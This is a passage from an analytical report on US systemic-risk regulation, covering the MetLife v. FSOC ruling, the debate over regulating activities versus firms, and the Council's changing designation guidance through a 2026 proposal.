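The Council had designated MetLife on the distress ground alone. Collyer observed that it had studied how closely MetLife was connected to other firms but had not projected what would happen if MetLife got into trouble. She wrote that this approach was "entirely consistent" with the Act's other ground, which concerns a company's activities. But the Council had not invoked that ground, so it could not rely on it in court.

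The distress ground requires a chain of causes in which the company's distress impairs markets or lending, and that impairment damages the economy. Under the activities ground, the Council does not have to start from the company's distress. The dissenting insurance expert had suggested in 2014 that the Council consider this ground for MetLife.

Switching grounds probably would not have saved the designation. Both grounds require the same threat to financial stability, which the Council's guidance defined only once, as severe impairment leading to significant economic damage. A list of connections would not meet that definition on either ground. The Council would still have had to explain how MetLife's activities could do that much damage while the company was healthy, which may be harder than explaining how its failure could.

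Collyer's remark was not a ruling on the activities ground, and no court has ruled on what the Council would need to prove under it. The remark also wasn't an endorsement of regulating activities instead of firms, since designation on either ground puts the whole company under supervision.

### Did the Council have to consider the cost?

MetLife also objected to the Council's refusal to consider the cost of designation, which is not among the ten statutory factors. The company said designation would cost it billions of dollars, force it to raise prices and drive it out of some markets. MetLife argued that the Council would therefore weaken the company it was trying to make safer.

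Collyer relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, a 2015 Supreme Court decision. Congress had told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate certain power plants if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary". The agency estimated that its rules would cost $9.6 billion a year, but it treated cost as irrelevant to the decision to regulate. The Supreme Court held that this was unreasonable because "appropriate" naturally covers all the relevant factors, including cost.

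She applied the case to MetLife in four steps:

1. The Act tells the Council to consider, besides the ten factors, any other "risk-related factors" that it "deems appropriate".
2. After *Michigan*, the word "appropriate" includes cost, as long as cost is related to risk.
3. Cost is related to risk, because billions of dollars of new costs could make MetLife more likely to get into distress.
4. The Council ignored cost completely, so nobody could know whether designation would do "significantly more harm than good".

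This is the weakest part of the opinion. In the Clean Air Act, "appropriate" described the decision to regulate, but in Dodd-Frank it describes which extra risk factors the Council should add to a list, a choice Congress left to the Council. The third step also supports a much narrower duty than the fourth. If cost matters only because it could make MetLife more fragile, the Council has to consider that effect, but it does not have to weigh the total costs to customers and shareholders against the benefits to the economy.

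Even the narrow version is open to question, because a costly rule can still reduce risk. Holding more capital is expensive for an insurer but makes it less likely to fail. The Council could have made this argument, but according to Collyer it never answered MetLife's claim about fragility.

The Council also argued that it could not have measured the cost, because in December 2014 the Federal Reserve had not yet written any specific rules for MetLife. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal group that supported the Council on appeal, said that this made considering costs "essentially impossible". Collyer answered that a court can uphold a decision only for the reasons the agency gave at the time. The Council had said that cost was irrelevant, not that it was too early to measure.

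Her answer is sound as law, but any figure the Council had produced in 2014 would still have been largely a guess about rules that did not exist. Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew, who had chaired the Council when it designated MetLife, said Congress had good reasons not to require a formal cost-benefit analysis, because the requirement would make it harder for the Council to act against a future crisis.

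The costs were real, though. MetLife had said it was considering breaking up its business to escape designation, according to Fortune (2016). Supporters of designation might see a smaller, simpler MetLife as a benefit, so the result of a cost-benefit analysis would depend heavily on what the Council chose to count as a cost or a benefit.

### Lew's criticism

After Collyer unsealed the opinion on 7 April 2016, Lew said it "dangerously ignores the lessons of the financial crisis" (Goolik 2016, *Lew*). He accused the court of imposing requirements that Congress had never enacted and of overturning a judgement shared by the head of every federal financial regulator.

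He also said that the ruling left MetLife with less oversight than before the crisis. This was accurate at the federal level, because the Federal Reserve had supervised MetLife as a holding company before 2008 but stopped once MetLife sold its bank. AFR, a coalition that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, added that the Council had cited MetLife's repeated use of federal emergency facilities in 2008 and 2009 (AFR, 2016).

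Lew's complaint about new requirements is fair on cost, because Collyer read a duty to consider it into general words. It is less fair on vulnerability and economic damage, because the Council had written those standards itself. Hal Scott, a law professor, argued in The Washington Times (2016) that Collyer had decided only that the Council failed to meet the legal standard for making its decision, not whether MetLife was systemically important. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2016) also thought she had decided the case on relatively narrow grounds of administrative law.

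Collyer did not need to decide whether size alone can make a company systemic under Dodd-Frank, because the Council had never claimed that MetLife's size was enough. Most of the Council's 341 pages were about what MetLife owed, to whom, and what it would have to sell. Some of MetLife's supporters still read the ruling as deciding the question. The life insurers' trade association ACLI (2016) welcomed it with the correct comment that under the Act "size alone does not make a company systemic".

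### How the appeal ended

The government appealed on 8 April 2016. Former Federal Reserve chairmen Ben Bernanke and Paul Volcker filed in support of the Council, as did Christopher Dodd and Barney Frank, after whom the Act is named. So did Viral Acharya and Robert Engle, two of the economists behind the SRISK measure. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the fund industry's Investment Company Institute supported MetLife. MetLife argued that Congress had not given the Council "a roving mandate to designate every large financial company".

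The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) heard the case on 24 October 2016, two weeks before the presidential election, but never ruled. The court paused the appeal in May 2017, after the change of administration, according to Law360's *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight*. In August it extended the pause indefinitely at MetLife's request, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. On 18 January 2018 the Financial Stability Oversight Council and MetLife asked the court to dismiss the appeal for good, in their *Joint Stipulated Motion to Voluntarily Dismiss Appeal* (2018). The court did so five days later in its *Order* (2018).

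Lew's successor, Steven Mnuchin, welcomed the settlement and said that a majority of the Council's voting members had recommended it. In the Treasury Department's *Secretary Mnuchin Statement on the MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, he promised to revise the guidance in line with Treasury's November 2017 recommendations. These called for the Council to assess how likely a company was to fall into distress and to designate it only if the benefits outweighed the costs. The Council adopted both changes in 2019.

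MetLife (2018) announced that, under the settlement, it would join the Council in asking Collyer to vacate, or cancel, the part of her opinion about cost-benefit analysis, and that neither side would ask her to set aside anything else. It is unclear whether she granted the request. The agreement still shows that the Council was willing to accept her rulings on vulnerability and economic damage but did not want a legal duty to weigh costs, even under a Treasury Secretary who favoured weighing them.

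Collyer's opinion has limited force as precedent. A federal district judge's decision does not bind other judges, even in the same court, and the appeals court did not issue its own ruling. But Dodd-Frank lets any designated company sue in Washington, whatever its home state, so the next challenger could sue in the same court, where Collyer's opinion would be the obvious starting point.

The Council can meet her two objections about the guidance fairly easily, by following what it has published or by changing it openly and giving reasons. The objection about cost would be harder to meet if other judges adopted it, because it rests on the statute, which the Council cannot rewrite. Courts would also defer to the Council less than it expected in 2016, when its appeal relied on two doctrines of deference to agencies. The Supreme Court has since narrowed one, in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), and overruled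 the other, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

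## When is it better to regulate the activity than the firm?

Before the Council designated MetLife, the company's chief executive urged it to "adopt an activities-based approach to systemic risk, rather than an institutions-based approach". *Regulating Entities and Activities* (Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz, 2019) cites this as one of many industry objections that later became official policy. Regulators shifted their focus from firms to activities for asset managers in 2014 and began to do so for insurers in 2017. They had relied on industry-wide rules for money market funds from the start.

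It makes more sense to regulate the activity when a product is dangerous whoever sells it, and the firm when the danger comes from how it combines products that would be fairly safe on their own.

### What makes a rule activity-based?

In *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022), economists at the Bank for International Settlements, classify a rule by what regulators look at when they set it. An activity-based rule depends on one activity alone. A minimum down payment on mortgages is activity-based because it applies regardless of the lender's other business. An entity-based rule depends on more than one part of a firm's balance sheet. A bank's capital requirement is entity-based because it compares shareholders' money with everything the bank has lent or invested.

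What a rule measures and whom it covers are separate choices. A liquidity minimum for all mutual funds is entity-based because it applies to each fund's whole balance sheet, even though regulators haven't singled out any fund. People often use "entity-based" more loosely, to mean a rule for firms that regulators have singled out.

| | Limits one activity | Limits the whole balance sheet |
|---|---|---|
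| Same rule for everyone | Minimum down payments on mortgages | Liquidity minimums for mutual funds |
| Stricter for the most important firms | Tougher operating standards for dominant payment companies | Capital surcharges for global banks; designation of nonbanks |

Borio and colleagues prefer an activity rule when an activity can break down even at healthy firms and regulators can make it safer without looking at the rest of the firm. For example, a software fault could stop payments at a profitable company with plenty of capital, so operating standards would help but a capital requirement would not.

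The economists prefer entity rules when firms fail because of the activities they combine. A bank can safely take deposits that customers may withdraw tomorrow if it keeps the money in cash, and it can safely make 30-year loans if it has 30-year funding. But if it uses the deposits to make the loans, it can face a run. Because so much of finance combines activities, the economists put entity rules at the core of financial stability regulation and use activity rules to reinforce them.

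### The case for regulating activities

Suppose three insurers sell the same annuity, which customers can cash in at any time. If the Council designates only the largest insurer, that company may have to hold more capital and raise its prices. Customers then have a reason to buy from the other two, and the risk moves to companies with less protection. A rule for the annuity itself, such as a notice period for withdrawals, would cover all three.

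The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Regulate Non-Banks by Focusing on Products and Activities* makes this argument about risk moving elsewhere. The think tank also objects that designation is slow and all-or-nothing, putting firms with modest risks under the same regime as firms with severe risks. The all-or-nothing objection is overstated, because the Federal Reserve can tailor its standards to each company.

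American mortgage lending shows how risk can move from one kind of firm to another. In *Congruent Financial Regulation*, Metrick and Tarullo (2021) trace home loans that did not qualify for guarantees from Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. Until the end of the twentieth century, a bank usually made such a loan, kept it, and had to fund part of it with its own equity. In the years before 2008, mortgage companies made many of these loans and passed them to trusts, which sold bonds backed by them. Some buyers of the bonds borrowed from money market funds. No regulator required capital at any point in this chain. After the crisis, much of the lending moved again, to loans that federal agencies guarantee and lenders package into securities. Metrick and Tarullo attribute these moves partly to regulation.

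In a discussion of *Congruent Financial Regulation*, Acharya (2021) cites the economist Larry White's "waterfall theorem," according to which risk travels through the financial sector until it reaches the balance sheet with the lowest capital requirement.

Activity rules have a similar weakness, because a firm can redesign the product to avoid them. Kress and colleagues point out that lawyers can turn the sale or lease of almost anything into a form of borrowing, such as a repo or a securities loan. A firm can also drop a newly regulated product at once, whereas a designated firm needs a Council vote to remove its designation. Firms therefore have less to lose from trying a risky new product if regulators can act only on the product and not on the firm.

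Supporters of activity rules also want specialists to write them, such as the SEC for investment funds and state regulators for insurance. Insurers and asset managers feared that the Federal Reserve would treat them like banks. When the Council proposed in March 2026 to put activities first again, ICI, the fund industry's trade body, welcomed the change in *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026) and said it had "long advocated" such an approach.

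The fear that the Federal Reserve would apply bank-style rules to insurers has become less persuasive. Congress passed a law in 2014 that let it tailor its capital standards to insurers, and it built a team of insurance specialists. Specialist regulators also tend to have narrower duties. A state insurance commissioner, for instance, has to protect policyholders, who may benefit when their insurer sells bonds quickly, even if the sale hurts everyone else who holds those bonds.

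Authority over activities is also badly divided in the United States. Kress and colleagues looked at mortgages, derivatives, short-term funding, cybersecurity and several other areas, and found no single federal regulator that could set rules for every firm engaged in any of them. They want Congress to create such a regulator. They say that without designation the Council would become "a glorified think tank". They admit that the existing agencies and the industry would probably resist a new regulator.

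#### When no firm has to fail

Activity rules have a clearer advantage when trouble spreads without any firm failing. Shin (2021), in *Discussion of "A congruence principle for financial regulation"*, argues that trouble doesn't spread only through one default causing the next, because a sudden rise in the collateral that lenders demand can spread it on its own.

Suppose a repo lender will lend $98 against a $100 government bond. The $2 gap is a haircut of 2 percent. A hedge fund with $2 billion of its own money can then hold $100 billion of bonds. If lenders raise the haircut to 4 percent, the same $2 billion supports only $50 billion of bonds, so the fund has to sell half its holdings. If many funds sell together, prices fall and lenders may raise haircuts again, even though no one has defaulted.

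Regulators who base designation on one company's distress could easily overlook this danger. A minimum haircut for every borrower, in calm markets as well as bad ones, would limit how much the funds could borrow.

#### Does an activity rule treat competitors equally?

An activity rule designed to protect the financial system should often be stricter for larger firms. According to Borio and colleagues, an outage at a company that handles most of the payments in a market does more harm than one at a small competitor, so regulators should hold the larger company to tighter standards. This would favour the small competitor, as designation does.

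The slogan "same activity, same risk, same regulation" also assumes that an activity carries the same risk wherever it takes place. BBVA Research (2021), the research arm of a Spanish bank, gives bank lending as the clearest case where this may not hold. A bank that funds a business loan with deposits can face a run, but a fund whose investors have committed their money for ten years cannot, and identical rules for the loan would not account for that difference.

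Kress and colleagues defend unequal treatment. Lenders may charge a large firm less because they expect the government to rescue it, and the cost of designation helps to offset that advantage. This argument is reasonable if designation picks the right firms, but it is much weaker for a company that the Council has designated by mistake.

### The case for regulating firms

Creditors of a troubled company will try to get their money back any way they can. In 2008, while AIG was handing over collateral on its swaps, the borrowers in its securities lending business returned their securities and asked for their cash. The two businesses were in different subsidiaries, and each made the other's problem worse. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers also depended on several kinds of short-term borrowing.

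Whole-firm rules can account for this because regulators base them on the total. Regulators can require enough liquid assets to cover all the money that might leave, and can consider how hard the firm's assets would be to sell and who would lose if it failed. Money and Banking's *FSOC and Systemic Risk* (2017) doubts that activity rules alone could limit systemic risk, at least at firms that can hide their risk-taking off the balance sheet.

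Someone also has to prepare for the firm's failure. The Dodd-Frank Act gave the FDIC a process for taking over a failing financial company. The FDIC would move the company's subsidiaries to a temporary company, wipe out the shareholders and turn creditors' claims into shares, so that the subsidiaries could keep operating. The government can use this process on a company the Council has never designated. But it would have no resolution plan from the company, and nobody would have required the company to issue enough long-term debt to make the process work. The Federal Reserve had this problem in 2008, when Bear Stearns and AIG, neither of which it supervised, asked for help.

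These benefits are the best argument for designation, but they are still largely theoretical for nonbanks. The Federal Reserve proposed capital standards for designated insurers in 2016 but had not finished them when the last designated company left the regime. The government has also never used the takeover process.

Kress and colleagues also argue that regulators can identify dangerous firms more easily than dangerous activities. They cite research in which the SRISK measure, applied to past data, ranked Lehman, Bear Stearns and Fannie Mae among the main contributors to systemic risk as early as 2005. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers developed the measure after the crisis. The Council's members also disagreed about Prudential, even though they had the company's confidential data. Kress and colleagues are probably still right that firms are easier to identify,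 because there are only a few dozen very large nonbanks and no limit to the number of products that firms could invent.

### An example where each approach misses something

In a hypothetical housing boom, 100 lenders each make $5 billion of mortgage loans with no down payment. They package many of the loans into bonds, and an insurance group buys $72 billion of the bonds. The group has raised $90 billion of short-term money, $30 billion each from securities lending, commercial paper and contracts that customers can cash in. An activity rule for each source requires the group to hold 20 percent of the money raised in cash, which comes to $18 billion.

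House prices then fall. If half the money from one source leaves, the group has enough cash to pay out the $15 billion. But if half the money leaves from all three, it has to pay out $45 billion and can raise the missing $27 billion only by selling mortgage bonds in a falling market. The group followed every activity rule, but none of the rules took account of its other borrowing. A supervisor of the whole group could have seen the $90 billion and required more cash or longer-term debt.

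Regulators could instead raise each activity rule to 50 percent. That would protect this group, but it would also burden a company that used only one of these sources and had long-term funding for everything else. The rule doesn't depend on the rest of the balance sheet, so both companies would face the same requirement.

Supervising the insurance group would do little about the loans. If a quarter of the borrowers default and lenders recover 80 cents on the dollar from those loans, the total loss is $25 billion, or $250 million per lender. Each lender is a tenth of the size that the Council required in its 2012 filter, so the Council would have had little reason to study any of them. A minimum down payment of 20 percent would have applied to all 100 lenders and absorbed most of the loss.

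Kress and colleagues use AIG and the small mortgage lenders of the 2000s to argue that regulators need to oversee both firms and activities. Congress did some of both in 2010, when it created the designation power and set minimum standards for all home mortgage lenders.

### Similar strictness without identical rules

Metrick and Tarullo suggest combining the two approaches through "congruence", which means regulating similar risks to financial stability with similar strictness, whatever a firm's legal form. The rules themselves could differ. For example, they would probably not apply the banks' liquidity coverage ratio to money market funds, but would look for a rule that suited the funds better and protected the system equally well.

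Regulators probably could not organize everything by activity. Capital requirements work only where someone already regulates the whole firm, which is not true of many borrowers in the repo market. For those borrowers, regulators could instead set minimum haircuts and margins on the transactions and align them with banks' capital requirements.

Metrick and Tarullo also want regulators to write rules broadly enough to cover new products by default. A product's inventor could then ask for an exemption by showing that it was safe. This would remove much of the delay in spotting new risks, though it would burden harmless products too. They concede that a comprehensive system is more of an aspiration than a plan. Regulators would also have to decide how large a haircut is as strict as a given capital requirement, and reasonable people would disagree.

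### Asset managers: from firms to products

The Council first considered whether asset managers might need designation. At its request, the Office of Financial Research published a report on the industry in September 2013. The report estimated that American managers oversaw about $53 trillion in assets, and it described several dangers. Managers might crowd into the same investments in search of higher returns, investors might quickly withdraw from funds whose holdings were hard to sell, and funds might borrow too much. The failure of a large management firm could also cause disruption.

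Fund companies objected strongly, and the SEC invited public comment on the report. Their main argument was that managers invest other people's money. If a fund loses value, its investors bear the loss, and the manager's creditors have no claim on the fund's assets. Clients can also move their money to another manager, and managers close funds every year with little notice from anyone.

This is a good objection to designating a manager because of the trillions it oversees, but it does not address the risk of withdrawals. If investors leave many bond funds at once, the funds have to sell bonds even if their managers are financially sound, and the sales do not involve the managers' creditors. Since this could happen at small and large managers alike, industry-wide rules suit the risk better than designating individual managers.

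In July 2014 the Council told its staff to focus on products and activities, and in December it asked for public comment. By 2016 it had set up a working group on borrowing by hedge funds but had recommended no new rules for asset managers. In October 2016 the SEC used its own powers to limit hard-to-sell investments to 15 percent of a mutual fund's net assets and to require most funds to manage their liquidity more carefully.

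International regulators also shifted their focus from firms to activities. In January 2014 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates regulators from the major economies, proposed to assess any investment fund with more than $100 billion in assets. A second draft in 2015 also covered large asset managers. The FSB set the project aside in July 2015 to work on the risks of asset management activities, and published recommendations on withdrawals and borrowing in 2017.

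Borio and colleagues point out that the FSB called these measures activity-based even though the main rules for funds apply to a fund's whole balance sheet. They also think the rules do too little for the financial system. A fund that has to protect its own liquidity may hoard cash or sell assets in a crisis, which protects its investors but makes prices fall further.

Regulators gave up on singling out the largest funds and managers, but they kept entity-based rules and applied them to every fund. The episode therefore provides little evidence about how a purely activity-based system would perform.

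### Insurers: the rise and end of a global list

In July 2013, the FSB named nine companies, including AIG, MetLife and Prudential Financial, in its first list of global systemically important insurers. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which sets standards for insurance regulators, had designed a selection method that gave size only 5 percent of the weight, against 45 percent for nontraditional and noninsurance activities and 40 percent for links with other firms. The FSB therefore selected firms largely by what they did, and then asked their home regulators to supervise each corporate group more strictly.

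In November 2017, a week after the US Treasury recommended that the Council put activities first, the FSB announced that it would not publish a new list that year and said that the supervisors' association was working on an activities-based approach. In its first paper on that approach, issued a few weeks later, the association tentatively concluded that exposure to other firms was mainly an issue at the level of individual companies. Regulators writing a rule for one kind of annuity cannot tell from the annuity alone how much an insurer owes to large banks.

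The association's "holistic framework", adopted in November 2019, extended many of the requirements for liquidity planning and crisis management to a wider group of insurers, in proportion to their risks. It also set up yearly monitoring of the whole sector and of several dozen of the largest groups individually. The FSB suspended its list while the framework took effect, then discontinued the list in December 2022. It kept the right to publicly name an insurer as systemically important and planned to review the arrangement in 2025.

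The Congressional Research Service's *Activities-Based Regulation and Systemic Risk* describes this as a shift from regulating institutions to regulating activities, and adds that the two are not mutually exclusive. The final framework kept much of both. Its main change was to replace a short public list of insurers with graduated supervision of many more, so a company's obligations no longer jumped suddenly when it was added to the list.

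The public lost a clear statement of which insurers mattered most. It is hard to say how much protection it also lost, because the extra capital that regulators had planned for listed insurers never took effect, and no listed insurer failed while the list was in use.

### Money market funds and the one use of section 120

Money market funds are the best case for regulating an activity, because the 2008 run spread through a practice common to the whole industry. If the Council had designated a few big funds, investors who disliked the new restrictions could have moved their money to funds that weren't designated.

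It still took years to agree on a rule. The SEC made modest changes in 2010, but in August 2012 its chair gave up on a stronger plan because three of the five commissioners opposed it. Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner then asked the Council to use section 120. In November the Council published three options for comment:

- let the price of a fund's shares move with the value of its investments
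- require a reserve of up to 1 percent against losses, and hold back 3 percent of a large investor's balance for 30 days after a withdrawal
- require a reserve of 3 percent, possibly with other safeguards

The Council never finalized this recommendation, so the only use of section 120 was never completed. The SEC adopted its own rule in July 2014. It required institutional investors' funds to let their prices move if the funds held corporate or municipal debt. Funds for individuals and funds that held government debt could keep the fixed price of one dollar. The rule also let most funds that did not specialize in government debt charge a fee or suspend withdrawals (known as a gate) if their liquid assets fell too low. Kress and colleagues describe the rule as less strict than the Council's proposals.

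The Council probably helped prompt the SEC to act. Geithner had also raised the possibility of designating funds if the SEC did nothing, which would have given the Federal Reserve authority over funds that the SEC regulated. If that threat mattered, the activity route worked partly because the Council could also designate firms. But the route was slow. The main parts of the rule took effect in October 2016, eight years after the run, while the Federal Reserve issued GE Capital's standards two years after the company was designated.

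#### The run of March 2020

The new rule led investors to move roughly $1 trillion from "prime" funds, which hold corporate debt, to government funds before the 2016 deadline. This made the industry safer, because government debt is much easier to sell in a crisis.

The prime funds that remained were still vulnerable. In two weeks in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, investors withdrew about $100 billion from prime funds offered publicly to institutions, or 30 percent of the funds' assets. The Federal Reserve again set up an emergency program to support money market funds.

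The threat of a gate seems to have made the run worse. A fund could impose a gate, suspending withdrawals, if its weekly liquid assets (cash and investments it could turn into cash within a week) fell below 30 percent of its total assets. Suppose a $10 billion fund has $3.5 billion of these assets. If investors withdraw $1 billion, the fund is left with $2.5 billion out of $9 billion, or about 28 percent, and can block further withdrawals. An investor who sees the ratio falling has good reason to withdraw before that happens. Funds closer to the 30 percent threshold had larger withdrawals, although no prime fund imposed a gate.

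Metrick and Tarullo concluded that gates, fees and limits on the maturity of investments had proved inadequate for money market funds. In 2023 the SEC removed the gates and required the funds to hold more liquid assets.

The failure is not clear evidence against activity rules, because the gate depended on each fund's own balance sheet, which makes it entity-based under the definition that Borio and colleagues use. They would call a gate activity-based if market-wide developments triggered it. The Council's option of holding back part of each withdrawal might have worked better, since an investor who left early would still have had money at risk for a month. The 3 percent reserve would have helped more with losses, as in 2008, than with a rush for cash. Regulators tried neither, so although the run shows that this rule was badly designed, it is unclear whether a better one would have stopped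 it.

### Comparing the results

March 2020 is the closest thing to a test of the two approaches. According to Metrick and Tarullo, large banks, which had faced stricter whole-firm rules since the 2008 crisis, stayed well capitalized and helped steady the system, while many nonbanks and the markets they relied on needed emergency support. This suggests that whole-firm rules helped, but banks also have insured deposits and can borrow from the Federal Reserve, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from their capital rules.

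Regulators also chose the approach to suit the problem. They wrote industry-wide rules for money market funds because hundreds of funds had the same weakness, and they designated companies such as GE Capital because their balance sheets were unusually large. If money market funds had more trouble afterwards, the cause could be the funds themselves rather than the kind of rule.

No firm has gone through one crisis under designation and a similar one under activity regulation. GE Capital, AIG and Prudential come closest, since all three lost their designations between 2016 and 2018. But the Council did not recommend any activity rules to replace designation, so their later experience is evidence about reducing federal regulation rather than shifting it to activities.

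## Why does the Council keep changing its approach?

The Council has published guidance on its designation power three times, in 2012, 2019 and 2023, and it proposed a fourth version in March 2026. Congress did not change section 113, which grants that power, during this period. Each rewrite followed a change of party in the White House. The 2023 guidance mostly undid the 2019 version, and the 2026 proposal would mostly undo the 2023 guidance.

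The versions differ most on when the Council should designate a company. In 2019 the Council made designation a last resort, to be used only when regulators could not or did not address a risk by restricting an activity. In 2023 it decided it could designate a company first if that looked like the better tool. The 2026 proposal would make designation a last resort again.

None of the rewrites has led to a designation. The Council last designated a company, MetLife, in December 2014, and the official accounts of its July and September 2026 meetings report no new designations.

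### The four versions compared

| | 2012 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do activities come first? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Must benefits justify costs? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does the Council assess the likelihood of distress? | Disputed: it promised to assess "vulnerability" | Yes | No | Yes, but distress need not be likely |
| What is a threat to financial stability? | Impairment of markets or lending that does "significant damage" to the economy | The same, but with "severe damage" | Events that could "substantially impair" the system's ability to support economic activity | "Severe damage" again |
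| How can a company avoid designation? | Stay below the Stage 1 thresholds (no guarantee), or contest the Council's case | Reduce its risks during the review, or show that regulators have dealt with them | Much the same, with at least 60 days' notice before a vote on an in-depth review | Take steps the Council identifies, generally within 180 days |

In 2019, the Council added the tests for cost and likelihood after the MetLife ruling. It also dropped the numerical filter and cut the process from three stages to two, and later versions kept both changes.

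The Financial Stability Oversight Council still supported regulating activities in 2023. It wrote that it was putting designation "on equal footing with its other powers" and expected to keep dealing with most risks through existing regulators. The versions therefore differ less in practice than they appear to in the table, except when regulators are slow or unwilling to act.

### How the activities-based procedure works

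The procedure in the 2026 proposal has two steps and closely follows the 2019 version. In the first, the Council and other regulators watch markets for products and practices that could cause widespread harm. When they find one, the Council asks four questions. For hedge funds that borrow heavily against government bonds, the answers might look like this:

1. **What could set off the trouble, and what weaknesses would make it worse?** Lenders could suddenly demand more collateral from funds that have little money of their own.
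2. **How would it spread?** The funds would sell bonds to repay their loans, which would lower prices for everyone else who owns them.
3. **What would it do to the financial system?** The Council would ask how large the losses could be, whether they would fall on a few firms or many, and whether existing rules already limit them.
4. **Could it do significant damage to the broader economy?** Banks that lost money on their bonds might lend less to ordinary businesses.

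The Council asked much the same about GE Capital, but it started with a company instead of a practice. The proposal also adds contagion as a fourth transmission channel to the three from 2012. Contagion occurs when investors withdraw money from firms that merely resemble a troubled one, as they did from other money market funds in 2008.

If the Council finds a risk that merits action, the second step is to ask regulators to deal with it. Most of this work would be informal and private. The Council could also make recommendations in its annual report, use section 120, or ask Congress for legislation where no regulator has authority.

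The proposal in the Federal Register adds another option, a written request. The Council would notify an agency of the risk and ask it to reply in writing by a set date, explaining what it plans to do, what effect it expects and how long the work will take. Unlike a section 120 recommendation, the request would not require a public comment period. The Council could use either tool first, or both together.

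An agency could still reply that it plans to do very little. The Council would then have to rely on persuasion, publicity and the possibility of designation, which may have helped move the SEC to act on money market funds. The Council could weaken its own activities-based approach by making designation less likely.

The procedure also suits some risks better than others. Even if only a few companies engage in a risky practice, the Council may prefer a remedy that covers everyone who does. Such a remedy would do little about a company like AIG, whose problems came from a combination of businesses.

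The Council expects staff at other agencies to do much of the monitoring. Its own budget for the 2027 fiscal year is $9.3 million, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026).

### Economic growth as a stability concern

In 2026 the Council also proposed treating "impediments to economic growth and economic security" as a weakness in the financial system, alongside leverage, short-term funding and concentration. It would consider whether financial rules impose "undue burdens" that hold back growth. On this view, too much regulation could put financial stability at risk.

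When the economy is growing, companies and households find it easier to repay their debts, and banks can add to their capital from profits. But risks also tend to build up in good years, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank. A Council that gave heavy weight to growth might have been especially reluctant to intervene during those years.

The new factor is also hard to apply consistently. Almost any capital requirement makes some loans more expensive, so a company could call it an impediment to growth. The Council defines economic security as the country's ability to preserve "fiscal capacity, productive dynamism, and access to critical resources and markets", which could cover a large part of government policy. In the same proposal, the Council removed "destabilizing activities" from its list of weaknesses because it considered the term poorly defined and circular, and much the same objection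 applies to the new factor.

### A way out before designation

Under the 2023 guidance, a company under review can already submit evidence, meet staff and reduce its risks before the Council decides whether to study it in depth. The 2026 proposal adds what the Council calls an "off-ramp". After the preliminary review, the Council would identify steps that the company or its regulators could take, and would generally expect the problem to be fixed within 180 days. If it was, the Council could end the review.

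The Council might have asked a company like GE Capital to borrow less through commercial paper and more through long-term debt. That would have reduced one of the main dangers without years of extra supervision. The company would also have known what it needed to change, which the 2012 process often failed to make clear before designation.

But a company that took the off-ramp would not get a permanent supervisor. It could go back to short-term borrowing a few years later, and the Council would have to notice and start the designation process again. A designated company cannot do this as easily, because the Federal Reserve examines it continuously and sets its liquidity requirements.

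The 180 days could also be a problem in a crisis. About as much time passed between the rescue of Bear Stearns in March 2008 and the failure of Lehman Brothers in September. The Council would keep its emergency power to act faster, but it would have to recognize the emergency in time, so the off-ramp suits risks that build up slowly.

### Should designation be the last resort?

Before the Council adopted its 2019 approach, former Treasury secretaries Timothy Geithner and Jacob Lew and former Federal Reserve chairs Ben Bernanke and Janet Yellen warned in a joint letter that it would leave regulators unable to stop dangerous risks from building up at large nonbanks. Yellen became Treasury Secretary in 2021 and chaired the Council when it reversed the approach in 2023.

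The 2023 Council objected that, under the 2019 guidance, it had to wait while other regulators decided what to do, even if a company was becoming dangerous. The 2026 Council partly agrees, and its economic analysis lists delay as one of the proposal's main drawbacks, including for threats that designation could address more effectively. It accepts the delay because a rule for a whole activity can stop risk from moving to less regulated firms and does not put one company at a disadvantage.

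Both routes have been slow. The main parts of the money market fund rule took effect about four years after Geithner asked the Council to act, and GE Capital waited two years for its standards. If the Council had to finish one route before starting the other, protection could take six years at that pace, longer than a presidential term. The 2023 guidance allows the Council to work on both at once, which would avoid much of that delay. This is a good reason to prefer the 2023 approach, even for someone who thinks activity rules usually work better.

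### Can the Council estimate the benefits?

The 2023 Council dropped cost-benefit analysis because it thought financial crises were too unpredictable for a useful estimate. For example, if designating a company costs the economy $1 billion a year and a financial crisis would cost $5 trillion, designation pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a crisis by 0.02 percentage points, or 1 in 5,000. Nobody can measure a change that small, so whether someone supports designation will depend on whether they assume a reduction of 0.05 points or 0.01.

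The 2026 Council acknowledges that rare events make financial stability policy hard to quantify. It proposes to use ranges and, when it cannot estimate an effect, to explain why and consider that effect qualitatively. It could also use measures such as SRISK to judge whether designation would make the system safer.

The costs are uncertain too because, as the Council argued in the MetLife case, the Federal Reserve would not yet have written the company's rules. For companies with bank-like businesses, the Council now suggests using the cost of the rules for banks with at least $250 billion in assets. That might have worked reasonably well for GE Capital, but it would help little in estimating the cost to an insurer.

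A written analysis would still be useful because it would force the Council to state its assumptions, which outsiders could then challenge. It is harder to decide what should happen when the evidence is inconclusive. Under the 2026 proposal, the Council would designate a company only if the expected benefits justified the expected costs, so uncertainty would usually favour leaving the company alone. The 2023 Council thought that was the wrong default for a body that Congress had created to prevent rare disasters.

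### Can it estimate the likelihood of distress?

The Council had another reason for dropping the likelihood assessment in 2023. If it announced that a company was likely to get into trouble, creditors might pull out their money and cause the trouble the Council had predicted.

The 2026 proposal reduces this danger in two ways. The Council does not intend to name a company under review until it makes a final designation, although the company may reveal the review. The Council would also examine what could cause distress in an already weak economy, rather than try to show that distress was "reasonably likely". It would use evidence such as the company's leverage, its short-term debt and the market value of its assets compared with what it owes. When possible, it would put a number on the likelihood of distress.

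This is close to the middle position that Jonathan Macey took during the MetLife dispute. But the likelihood estimate would also affect the cost-benefit analysis. If the Council thought a company was unlikely to fail, it would estimate a smaller benefit from designation, even if the failure would be disastrous.

### "Significant" and "severe" damage

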